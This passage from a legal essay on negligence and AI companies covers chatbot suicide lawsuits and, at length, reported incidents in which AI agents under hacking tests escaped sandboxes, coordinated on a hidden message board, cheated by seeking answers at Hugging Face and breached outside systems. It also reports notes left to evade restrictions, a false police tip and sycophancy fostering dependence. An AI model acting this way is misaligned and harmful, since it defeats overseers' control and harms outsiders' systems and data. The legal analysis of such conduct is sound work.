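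In all eight original suits, the claimants allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o without reasonable safety testing and did not warn people about it. They also allege that features such as persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and increased sycophancy encouraged psychological dependence. Five of the suits concern deaths, including those of two minors.

In one of these suits, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that OpenAI accumulated extensive data about his suicidal thoughts. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the parents say safer designs were feasible, including a chatbot that ended conversations about self-harm and one that responded more robustly to a crisis. They also allege an adequate warning would have made him more sceptical of the chatbot and led to help from real people.

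Shamblin's parents and three other claimants add a claim of negligence per se, based on a California law against deliberately encouraging or helping someone to commit suicide. That claim looks difficult to prove because the crime requires deliberate conduct, and the company may not have known what its model was writing. The ordinary negligence claim only requires them to show that a reasonable company would have tested the model better.

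OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) calls this a central question in the coordinated cases. Even if OpenAI wins on this point, the negligence claims can continue, because service providers must also take reasonable care.

The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December 2026, and no jury has yet heard any of them. Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees it, appointed the claimants' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which names Microsoft as another defendant. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold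 OpenAI responsible.

One of the newer claimants is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death, and that it did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. If his account is accurate, OpenAI will find it harder than in *Raine* to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger, because Mathias died a year after the company withdrew the sycophantic update and eight months after the Raines sued. OpenAI could still argue that it had improved its safeguards in the meantime.

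### Free speech

Chatbot companies also argue that the First Amendment protects them no matter how careless they were. In its motion to dismiss *Garcia*, Character Technologies said that courts had consistently rejected negligence claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to commit suicide. AEI, a think tank, agrees that many precedents support this. For example, courts have dismissed claims that the game Dungeons & Dragons or violent video games led young people to kill themselves or others.

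Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she thought it had offered only analogies, without explaining why words put together by a language model count as speech. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that leaves a choice to an AI system is making an expressive choice of its own. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida therefore declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, but the company could argue the point again later.

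The free-speech defence is stronger against some complaints than others. Setzer's mother objected to what the chatbot wrote about sex and suicide, but also to the lack of age checks and of any way for users to exclude indecent content. A court can order a company to check its users' ages without judging anything the chatbot writes. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because it results from how the company trains the model but consists entirely of what the model writes. A judge who regards that writing as protected speech might bar the claim.

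### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

No jury has decided a negligence claim over a chatbot's effect on its user's mental health. The closest precedent is the Los Angeles verdict of 25 March 2026 against Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or K.G.M., testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and became addicted. Her lawyers blamed design features such as endless feeds, notifications and videos that play automatically.

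The jury had to answer separate questions about each company. As Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial*, the jurors decided that:

- both companies were negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and this was a substantial factor in harming her
- both knew that the design or operation was dangerous, or likely to be dangerous, when a minor used the platform
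- both failed to warn adequately of the danger, which contributed to the harm
- both acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed punitive damages

Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim. Schulze and Leib (2026) report in *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages* that the jury voted ten to two on every question about negligence and the failure to warn. TikTok and Snap, which Kaley had also sued, settled before the trial without admitting wrongdoing.

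Meta blamed Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. These arguments did not defeat her claim, because she only had to show that the platforms were a substantial factor in causing them. The same approach could help a family whose child was unwell before using a chatbot, although a user's own act can make causation harder to prove.

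On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial, Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported. She also refused to overturn the verdict. Kuhl found sufficient evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley and that Meta had consciously disregarded its young users' safety, according to passages Kaley's lawyers quote in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). Both companies plan to appeal, The American Bazaar (2026) reported.

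The verdict makes it more plausible that a jury would blame a chatbot company for encouraging a young user's dependence. Claimants in the ChatGPT cases make similar complaints about features that keep people talking. But the evidence against Meta and YouTube concerned products that had been popular with children for many years. It would be harder to show that a company knew about the dangers of a model it had just released.

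Another important difference is how jurors can treat content. Kuhl told the jurors to ignore the posts and videos Kaley had seen, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. They could do this because an endless feed is recognisable whatever appears in it, whereas jurors could hardly assess a sycophantic chatbot without reading its messages. But Section 230 probably protects chatbot companies less, since their own models write those messages. The main dispute is therefore likely to be about the First Amendment, which the Los Angeles jury did not have to consider.

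### Distress and financial loss

Kaley sued over anxiety, depression and body image problems. Her award shows that a psychological injury can be enough for a negligence verdict, at least in a California trial court. That is encouraging for some claimants in JCCP 5431, such as Allan Brooks, who alleges a delusional disorder but no physical injury. His lawyers call the suit a personal injury action, which is probably the right strategy, because courts are more willing to compensate serious mental illness than ordinary distress.

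Someone whose only harm was being very upset would have more trouble, even with a claim for intentionally causing distress. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that Conway dismissed that claim in *Garcia* because the conduct alleged was not outrageous enough. If the conduct alleged in a case about a 14-year-old user who died does not meet that standard, a similar claim by an adult who was unhappy for a week while using the GPT-4o update has almost no chance.

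The rule against compensating purely economic loss makes it hard for people who lose money by relying on a chatbot to recover it, so Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for the worst cases. State governments have another option. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate count about the testing of AI agents.

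The nine states suing OpenAI mainly claim that it misled consumers, so they can avoid much of the argument over duty. The harms they allege include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, the last of which would be hard for an individual to pursue in negligence. But the claims depend on what OpenAI said about its product, so a company that released an equally dangerous chatbot and made no promises about its safety would be harder to sue. In late 2026, all the states' suits were at an early stage and their allegations were untested.

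### Strangers whom a user harms

When a chatbot user attacks someone, the victim often has a weaker legal claim against the company than the user does, even though the victim never chose the product. The law generally does not require anyone to control another adult or warn that person's potential victims.

The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty came from the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI can argue that it has no such relationship with its hundreds of millions of users, most of whom have never dealt with an employee.

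OpenAI makes a version of this argument in litigation over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. By late September 2026, OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company also relies on free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported in October that a widow who alleges ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband had told a federal court that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct.

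The argument about warnings answers only part of such a claim. If OpenAI's only fault was not calling the police, the claim can succeed only if OpenAI had a duty to act. If ChatGPT actively encouraged the gunman, the victims can argue that OpenAI helped create the danger and rely on the broad Florida rule that Conway applied in *Garcia*. They would still have to prove what ChatGPT wrote and that it affected what the gunman did.

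Two lawsuits over the same killing show why it matters whether the danger is to a chatbot's user or to someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in 2025. Her estate is suing OpenAI in a California state court, and his is suing in a federal court. Both allege that OpenAI negligently designed ChatGPT and failed to warn of its dangers, according to Courthouse News. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to halt the federal case because of the state one. He refused in April 2026, partly because what a company knew about the risk of self-harm may differ from what it knew about the risk of harm to others, Daily Journal reported.

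That distinction could help OpenAI in lawsuits brought by strangers. A company might know from its research that its chatbot can deepen a user's despair but have no evidence that it makes anyone violent. After the GPT-4o update, however, OpenAI wrote that the model had been fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI did not mention violence against other people, but a lawyer for a stranger injured after May 2025 could plausibly argue that the company should have considered that risk.

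Claims are stronger when someone has warned the company about a particular user. In a California suit filed in April 2026, an anonymous woman alleges that her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce defamatory, clinical-looking reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. She says she identified him to OpenAI and asked it to intervene (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). She also alleges that OpenAI's safety systems had deactivated his account and that employees then restored it.

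OpenAI says it first learned of the situation on 8 April, the day before she sued, and suspended the account that day. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. This early order protected her while the case continued, but did not settle when OpenAI knew about the danger or whether it had been negligent.

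A similar question arises from the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned the attacker's account in June 2025 and considered telling the police, but decided that the account's activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. Victims' families have sued, alleging that OpenAI should have warned of the danger. Because OpenAI admits that it had identified the account, it cannot claim that it knew nothing about the user, but it can still argue that what it had seen did not point to an imminent attack.

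A general duty to warn would do serious harm. If a company scanned the conversations of 500 million users every week and wrongly classed one in 10,000 of them as dangerous, it would report 50,000 harmless people to the police each time. People with violent thoughts might also stop discussing them with anyone. A narrower duty would avoid most of this harm. It could apply when a company's staff have reviewed an account and found a serious threat, or when an identifiable person has come forward with evidence that a user is targeting them. Blocking the account would often be a reasonable first step, and it intrudes far less than calling the police.

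## What could have been foreseen: AI agents that broke into other companies during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI says that some of the early signs are clearer in hindsight. A company that owes a duty of care only has to guard against risks that it knew or should have known about, so a court hearing a negligence claim over the attack would have to choose between these accounts. It would look at what OpenAI's staff had seen in the weeks before the attack, and it would have to decide how precisely a company needs to foresee a harm before a court can hold it responsible.

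### How much a company has to foresee

A defendant can be liable for an accident without having been able to foresee every detail of it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, Post Office workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys were playing there when a lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them, who was eight. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, and a burn is the same kind of harm however it happens.

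It is often unclear how broadly to define the kind of harm. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly let oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where welding at a wharf set it alight. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from Australia at the time, so held that damage by fire was unforeseeable, and the wharf's owner lost. If the judges had asked only whether the oil might damage the wharf somehow, the owner would have won, since the oil had also fouled the slipways. Five years later, the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire brought their own case with different evidence, and the Privy Council held that the ship's engineer should have realised there was a small risk of fire. Because there was no good reason to spill the oil, even that small risk was enough to make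 the ship's operators liable.

American courts may consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate cause, and the question tends to narrow as a case proceeds. In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), California's highest court explained that a judge deciding duty looks at a general category of careless conduct and the kind of harm it tends to cause. The jury can then consider how foreseeable the particular injury was. A company could therefore lose the argument about duty and still persuade the jury that it had no reason to expect the particular accident.

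An accident in an AI test can be described at several levels:

- **Narrow:** agents would use one particular unknown flaw to get out, and would then attack Hugging Face. Nobody could have predicted this in June 2026.
- **Intermediate:** a model told to hack, with some of its safeguards switched off, would get out of its test environment and break into another organisation's computers.
- **Broad:** something would go wrong in an AI test and someone would suffer. This is always foreseeable, so it does not help a court decide whether a company was careless.

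Defendants prefer the narrow description and claimants the broad one. The intermediate description is closest to the approach in *Hughes*, because it identifies the source of the danger and the type of harm but leaves out the mechanism. It still has two parts, and a company might have good reason to expect that its agents would reach the internet but less reason to expect that they would attack someone there.

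The person harmed usually has to be foreseeable as well. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged his parcel. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Judge Cardozo held that the guards had not wronged her, because nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to someone so far away. This reasoning is unlikely to help a developer whose agents get onto the internet, because the agents can then reach any connected computer. Hugging Face was also a more likely target than most companies because it hosts material related to tests like OpenAI's.

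### The warnings before the attack

The test behind the attack, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI says it designed the sandbox's controls partly to prevent unauthorised connections to the outside world. It had therefore foreseen, at least in a general way, that an agent might try to get out. OpenAI can still argue that it thought an escape very unlikely, because it also says the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time.

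Events from May onwards gave OpenAI reasons to revise that understanding. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried and failed to get onto the internet without permission. On 26 May, other agents succeeded. Agents had also begun using an internal software service as an improvised message board. OpenAI pieced much of this together after the attack, so these dates do not show what anyone knew in May. But OpenAI says one of its internal teams saw an agent using the message board in late May, and also saw agents going online without permission.

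On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff traced the activity to agents working on ExploitGym, which were using the message board and trying to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI later found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service the day before, but the on-call staff may not have known this at the time.

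Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, staff discovered the administrator-level break-in, opened a security incident, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' login details. They rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used to take control. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

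According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident were not aware of the message board and did not understand how significant the agents' communication was. This explanation probably would not help the company much in court, because American agency law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work if the information matters to their duties. The staff who responded to the alert on 27 June had identified the message board eight days before the security incident. A court could treat OpenAI as having known about the board from then on, and could also find the company careless because nobody told the people who needed to know.

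OpenAI has come close to conceding this. It said in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter account published the same day, it said that they "should have". A claimant's lawyer would much prefer "should", because it suggests that OpenAI fell short of a standard, not just that it could have responded earlier. Neither statement is an admission of negligence.

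Most public information about these warnings comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the sightings in May, the alert in June and the outage. OpenAI's account is good evidence of the warnings it includes, but much weaker evidence that there were no others.

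### The attack and its discovery

Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. They escaped the sandbox by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software inside it, then used exposed login details and further flaws to enter other organisations' systems.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

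Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected login details for several of the company's internal systems. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but that its other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account on another, unnamed service to store files. The harm was mainly stolen data and weakened security, which negligence law often does not compensate.

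Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged a different attack. OpenAI's agents had attacked its own research systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym tests that day.

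On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved. It contacted Hugging Face, which recognised some of the details from its own investigation, and the two companies concluded that they were probably seeing the same attack. The agents had first got into Hugging Face's servers nine days earlier. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

This delay is only weak evidence on foreseeability, because the signs OpenAI missed after 11 July cannot show what it knew on 7 July. The delay is more relevant to whether OpenAI monitored the test properly. The agents' activity at Hugging Face had largely ended by 13 July, so making the connection on 16 July would have spared Hugging Face some uncertainty but probably prevented little damage. An effective alert on 11 July might have stopped most of the attack.

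### Whether OpenAI should have expected it

By 7 July, OpenAI knew that agents taking this test had found one unknown flaw in the software around them, so it had good reason to expect that they might find another. Its best defence is probably that it repaired that flaw and that the agents then used different ones, which even the software's maker did not know about. But suppose a farmer's bull breaks through a fence, and the farmer mends the gap and puts the bull back in the field. If the bull then breaks through another part of the fence and tramples a neighbour's garden, the farmer knew that the bull was strong enough to break fences and inclined to do so, even though he did not know about that weak spot.

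OpenAI could also argue that the warnings concerned trouble inside its own network and some unauthorised browsing, and that an attack on another company is very different. This is a better argument, because a new type of victim is harder to foresee than a new type of flaw. However, OpenAI had told these agents to hack, had switched off some of the safeguards that might have restrained them, and had seen them take over software that was not part of their task. It seems to have had little reason to expect them to treat another company's systems any more carefully than its own.

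Other features of the test made an attack on outsiders more likely. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent and gave it tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI also knew that models often cheat, and its account of the incident describes decade-old research on the problem. A persistent model that can hack, cannot solve its task and tends to cheat may well look for the answers wherever they are. Each of these facts was known separately, but they are easier to put together in hindsight.

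One earlier episode would be especially strong evidence that the July attack was foreseeable, if OpenAI's staff knew about it at the time. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run found login details that six Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Even if it was not, it would have shown that OpenAI's agents would use other people's accounts at the company they later attacked. OpenAI does not say when it discovered this episode.

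Hindsight bias is a concern because a company that runs many tests receives many alerts, and a jury would hear mainly about the few that mattered. If a security tool raises 1,000 alerts a month and 999 are harmless, an employee who dismisses one is not necessarily careless. But staff investigated the alert of 27 June, found out what the agents were doing and let the test continue. The security incident of 5 July was even harder to overlook.

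What OpenAI could have foreseen therefore depends on the date. Before late May, it could plausibly have regarded an escape as a remote risk. By 27 June it had evidence that agents were getting around its controls, and by 7 July it would have been unreasonable to rule out another escape. An attack on an outside company was less certain, but it was similar enough to what OpenAI had already seen that a jury would probably find it foreseeable. OpenAI may still have taken reasonable care without better isolation if that isolation would have cost too much or ruined the test.

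OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to California's investigators. How strongly these show that it had notice depends largely on when it learned of each one. An incident from June that it discovered in September could not have warned it in July. Such an incident might still support an argument that OpenAI should have known, because a company that misses dozens of incidents may not be looking carefully enough. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

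### What state governments have done

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had been "on notice of the risks". They relied on press reports, including one that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get around OpenAI's restrictions, and another that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the amount of data from tests. The letter is therefore not independent evidence of what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's own technical report, published three weeks later, contains stronger evidence.

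The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop testing whether its models could carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could do so safely. They also told it to keep all records of the attack, any earlier intrusions and any concerns about the safety of its tests. Keeping these records could matter a great deal in a later negligence case, because those made before 11 July are the best evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen. The letter mentions possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy law, but does not accuse OpenAI of negligence.

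Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) in late August, and California served one on 30 September. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October also cited its admissions about Hugging Face, but only Iowa added a separate count over testing agents.

California's suit of 16 November is the most direct official challenge to OpenAI's testing. The state accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety. It claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Part of this claim is that the company misled the public about how safely it ran its tests. The state also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole community.

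California has not pleaded negligence, but what OpenAI knew would still matter, and the state may have to prove more than foreseeability. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. If a court applied the same standard to OpenAI, the state would have to prove that the company actually knew of the danger, not just that a reasonable company would have recognised it.

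A win for California would not produce a jury verdict on negligence either. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), California's highest court held that a judge, not a jury, decides cases under the Unfair Competition Law. But the judge might make findings about what OpenAI's staff knew and when. Those findings would be far more reliable than the complaint, in which the state alleges facts "based on information and belief".

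California is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a judge treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the judge counted every person OpenAI misled. The other remedies are probably more important. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

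OpenAI has not publicly addressed foreseeability in any detail. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The first point could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case if every major lab had identified the problem before July, because OpenAI would then find it harder to call the attack a surprise. If the labs identified it only afterwards, the point helps OpenAI more, because it suggests that competent developers had all underestimated the risk.

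Private groups have also mostly avoided negligence claims. LASST, the legal charity that sued OpenAI on 29 September, relies on California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That law covers anyone who "knowingly" gets into a computer system without permission, so it isn't enough for LASST to show that OpenAI should have expected the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reported that LASST alleges OpenAI knew its agents were out of control.

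LASST also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a company such as OpenAI from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law still allows the company to present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, so it would not settle the main dispute in a negligence case.

In November, four other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders, not damages, and makes no negligence claim. Hugging Face would be the most natural plaintiff in a negligence case, but it has chosen to work with OpenAI instead of suing.

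### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers soon reported break-ins by their own models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where it could have endangered people who had nothing to do with the test.

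In some ways these incidents were easier to foresee than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws to get out, whereas Anthropic's models were connected to the internet from the start. People often misconfigure computer networks. If someone tells a model to attack the machines it can reach and says they are all simulated, it will predictably attack any real ones among them.

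Anthropic could reply that it did not expect its models to ignore evidence that their surroundings were real. It judged their behaviour reckless and misaligned, though it found no attempt to hide anything. The reply is fairly weak under the intermediate description of the risk, because a connected model might attack a real company whether it ignored the evidence or never noticed it. A reasonable developer would want the test to be safe in both cases.

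Whether Anthropic had any warning depends on when it discovered each incident. If it noticed the first one promptly and then made a similar mistake, the later ones were clearly foreseeable. But its disclosures began nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that it may have found all four when it went back through old tests. In that case, none of them could have warned it about the others. Anthropic would still have to explain why it had not noticed the break-ins earlier, but it could more plausibly say that it had not ignored any warnings.

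Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). These confirmations show that the break-ins happened, but not that either company was careless.

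For both companies, the date of the test matters more than the date it was reported. Before 21 July, a developer that had seen no trouble in its own tests could argue that an attack on outsiders was still a theoretical risk. After OpenAI's announcement, any developer running a similar test was on notice that agents might escape and attack outsiders. By the end of August, developers could also read OpenAI's technical report, which describes the early signs in detail. A developer whose agents escaped and attacked outsiders in October would have almost no chance of persuading a jury that the attack was unforeseeable.

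Courts would also have to decide which incidents are similar enough to count as warnings. The non-profits' complaint cites press reports that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, that a Claude model got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia, and that another sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The attempt on the library is a fairly close precedent for a break-in at another organisation, but the false tip is not, though it might serve as a warning that agents can deceive the public.

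### The Medicare portal and the people affected

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor, but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

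The Medicare breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face. It would have been an excellent warning if OpenAI had known about it, because an agent had already entered another organisation's sensitive system. But the California complaint lists attacks on foreign government health databases among those that OpenAI and others identified only after the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, the breach did not give OpenAI actual notice in June. California could still argue that OpenAI should have detected it, since a company testing agents that can hack has an obvious reason to check which systems they have entered.

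California's complaint against OpenAI describes earlier incidents at the software package repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and the German website DseWiki. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

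People whose data has leaked can change their passwords, look for signs of fraud or check whether an intruder has left anything behind, but only if they know about the leak. A company that stays silent can therefore cause further damage that is easy to foresee, even if nobody could have foreseen the break-in. The date on which the company discovered the intrusion therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so it would be hard to criticise that warning as slow, although Hugging Face already knew about the attack.

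The Medicare case is more troubling because about three months passed between the breach and the warning. If OpenAI found the breach in September and told the government promptly, its main failure was detecting it so late. If it had known since late July, it left the government unaware for weeks that an outsider had entered a health system, while it was already publishing accounts of what its agents had done elsewhere. A court would need OpenAI's internal records to tell which is true.

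## How much precaution is reasonable

Even if OpenAI should have expected its agents to escape again in July 2026, a court would still have to decide how much precaution was enough. The best-known method compares the cost of the missing precaution with the harm it would have prevented.

### The Hand formula

This method comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeal over a barge that sank in New York Harbor. In January 1944, workers from a tug adjusted the ropes holding a row of six barges at a Manhattan pier, and the barges soon broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. It sank with its cargo of flour. Its owner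 claimed compensation, and the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless too.

Judge Learned Hand wrote that the care a barge owner must take depends on the probability that the barge will break loose (P), the loss if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that crews were constantly moving barges around the wartime harbour and were likely to make mistakes in their haste, so the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

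The court treated the collision and the sinking separately. Even if the bargee had been aboard and complained about the ropes, the tug's workers would have ignored him, so the barge's owner recovered the whole cost of the collision. But he would have noticed the leak and called for help, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. P × L should likewise include only the harm that the precaution in question would have prevented.

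Suppose a company plans a hacking test that has a 2% chance of causing a breach, which would cost outsiders $20 million. Isolating the test machines would cost $200,000 and reduce the chance to 0.5%. That would cut the expected loss by 1.5% of $20 million, or $300,000, so skipping the isolation would be negligent. If the breach would cost only $10 million, isolation would cut the expected loss by $150,000, and the company could reasonably skip it.

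Now suppose the company could also pay $120,000 for a monitoring system that halves whatever risk remains. In the $20 million case, once the machines are isolated, monitoring would save only another $50,000, which is less than it costs. Yet the two precautions would seem worth buying as a package, because together they would cost $320,000 and save $350,000. Assessing precautions one at a time avoids this mistake. It also prevents a company from excusing its failure to take one cheap precaution by pointing to everything else it spent on safety.

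### Unknown probabilities and unpriced harm

The formula is much harder to use for an unlikely catastrophe. Suppose a test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so a company that could remove the risk for $5 million would be negligent if it did not. If the chance is actually 1 in a million, the expected loss is $1 million and the company could skip the precaution. If it is 1 in 10,000, the company should be willing to spend up to $100 million.

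A company will not learn from experience which figure is right. If it has run the test 1,000 times without a catastrophe, it can be 95% confident only that the chance of one is below about 1 in 300 per test. To show that the chance is below 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 safe tests, all equally risky, and it would have replaced the model long before then. So someone has to guess the chance, and it is usually the company. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies keenest to develop and release models may be the ones that judge their own models safest, even if that judgment is irrational.

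Hand wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the statistics needed to estimate the probability of harm are never available. His formula is still useful when one side of the comparison is obviously larger, as when a company could have disconnected a test machine at almost no cost.

The loss can also be hard to price. A court can work out what a company spent on cleaning its servers, but it is less clear what a patient loses when a stranger's AI agent copies her medical records. If the court leaves out harms like this because nobody can price them, it will set L too low and require too little care.

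The formula also does not account for who gains and who loses. In the example with the $10 million breach, the company saves $200,000 by not isolating its machines, while outsiders bear an extra $150,000 of expected harm. The formula allows this because the saving is larger than the harm, even though the outsiders get none of the saving.

### *Bolton v. Stone* and substantial risks

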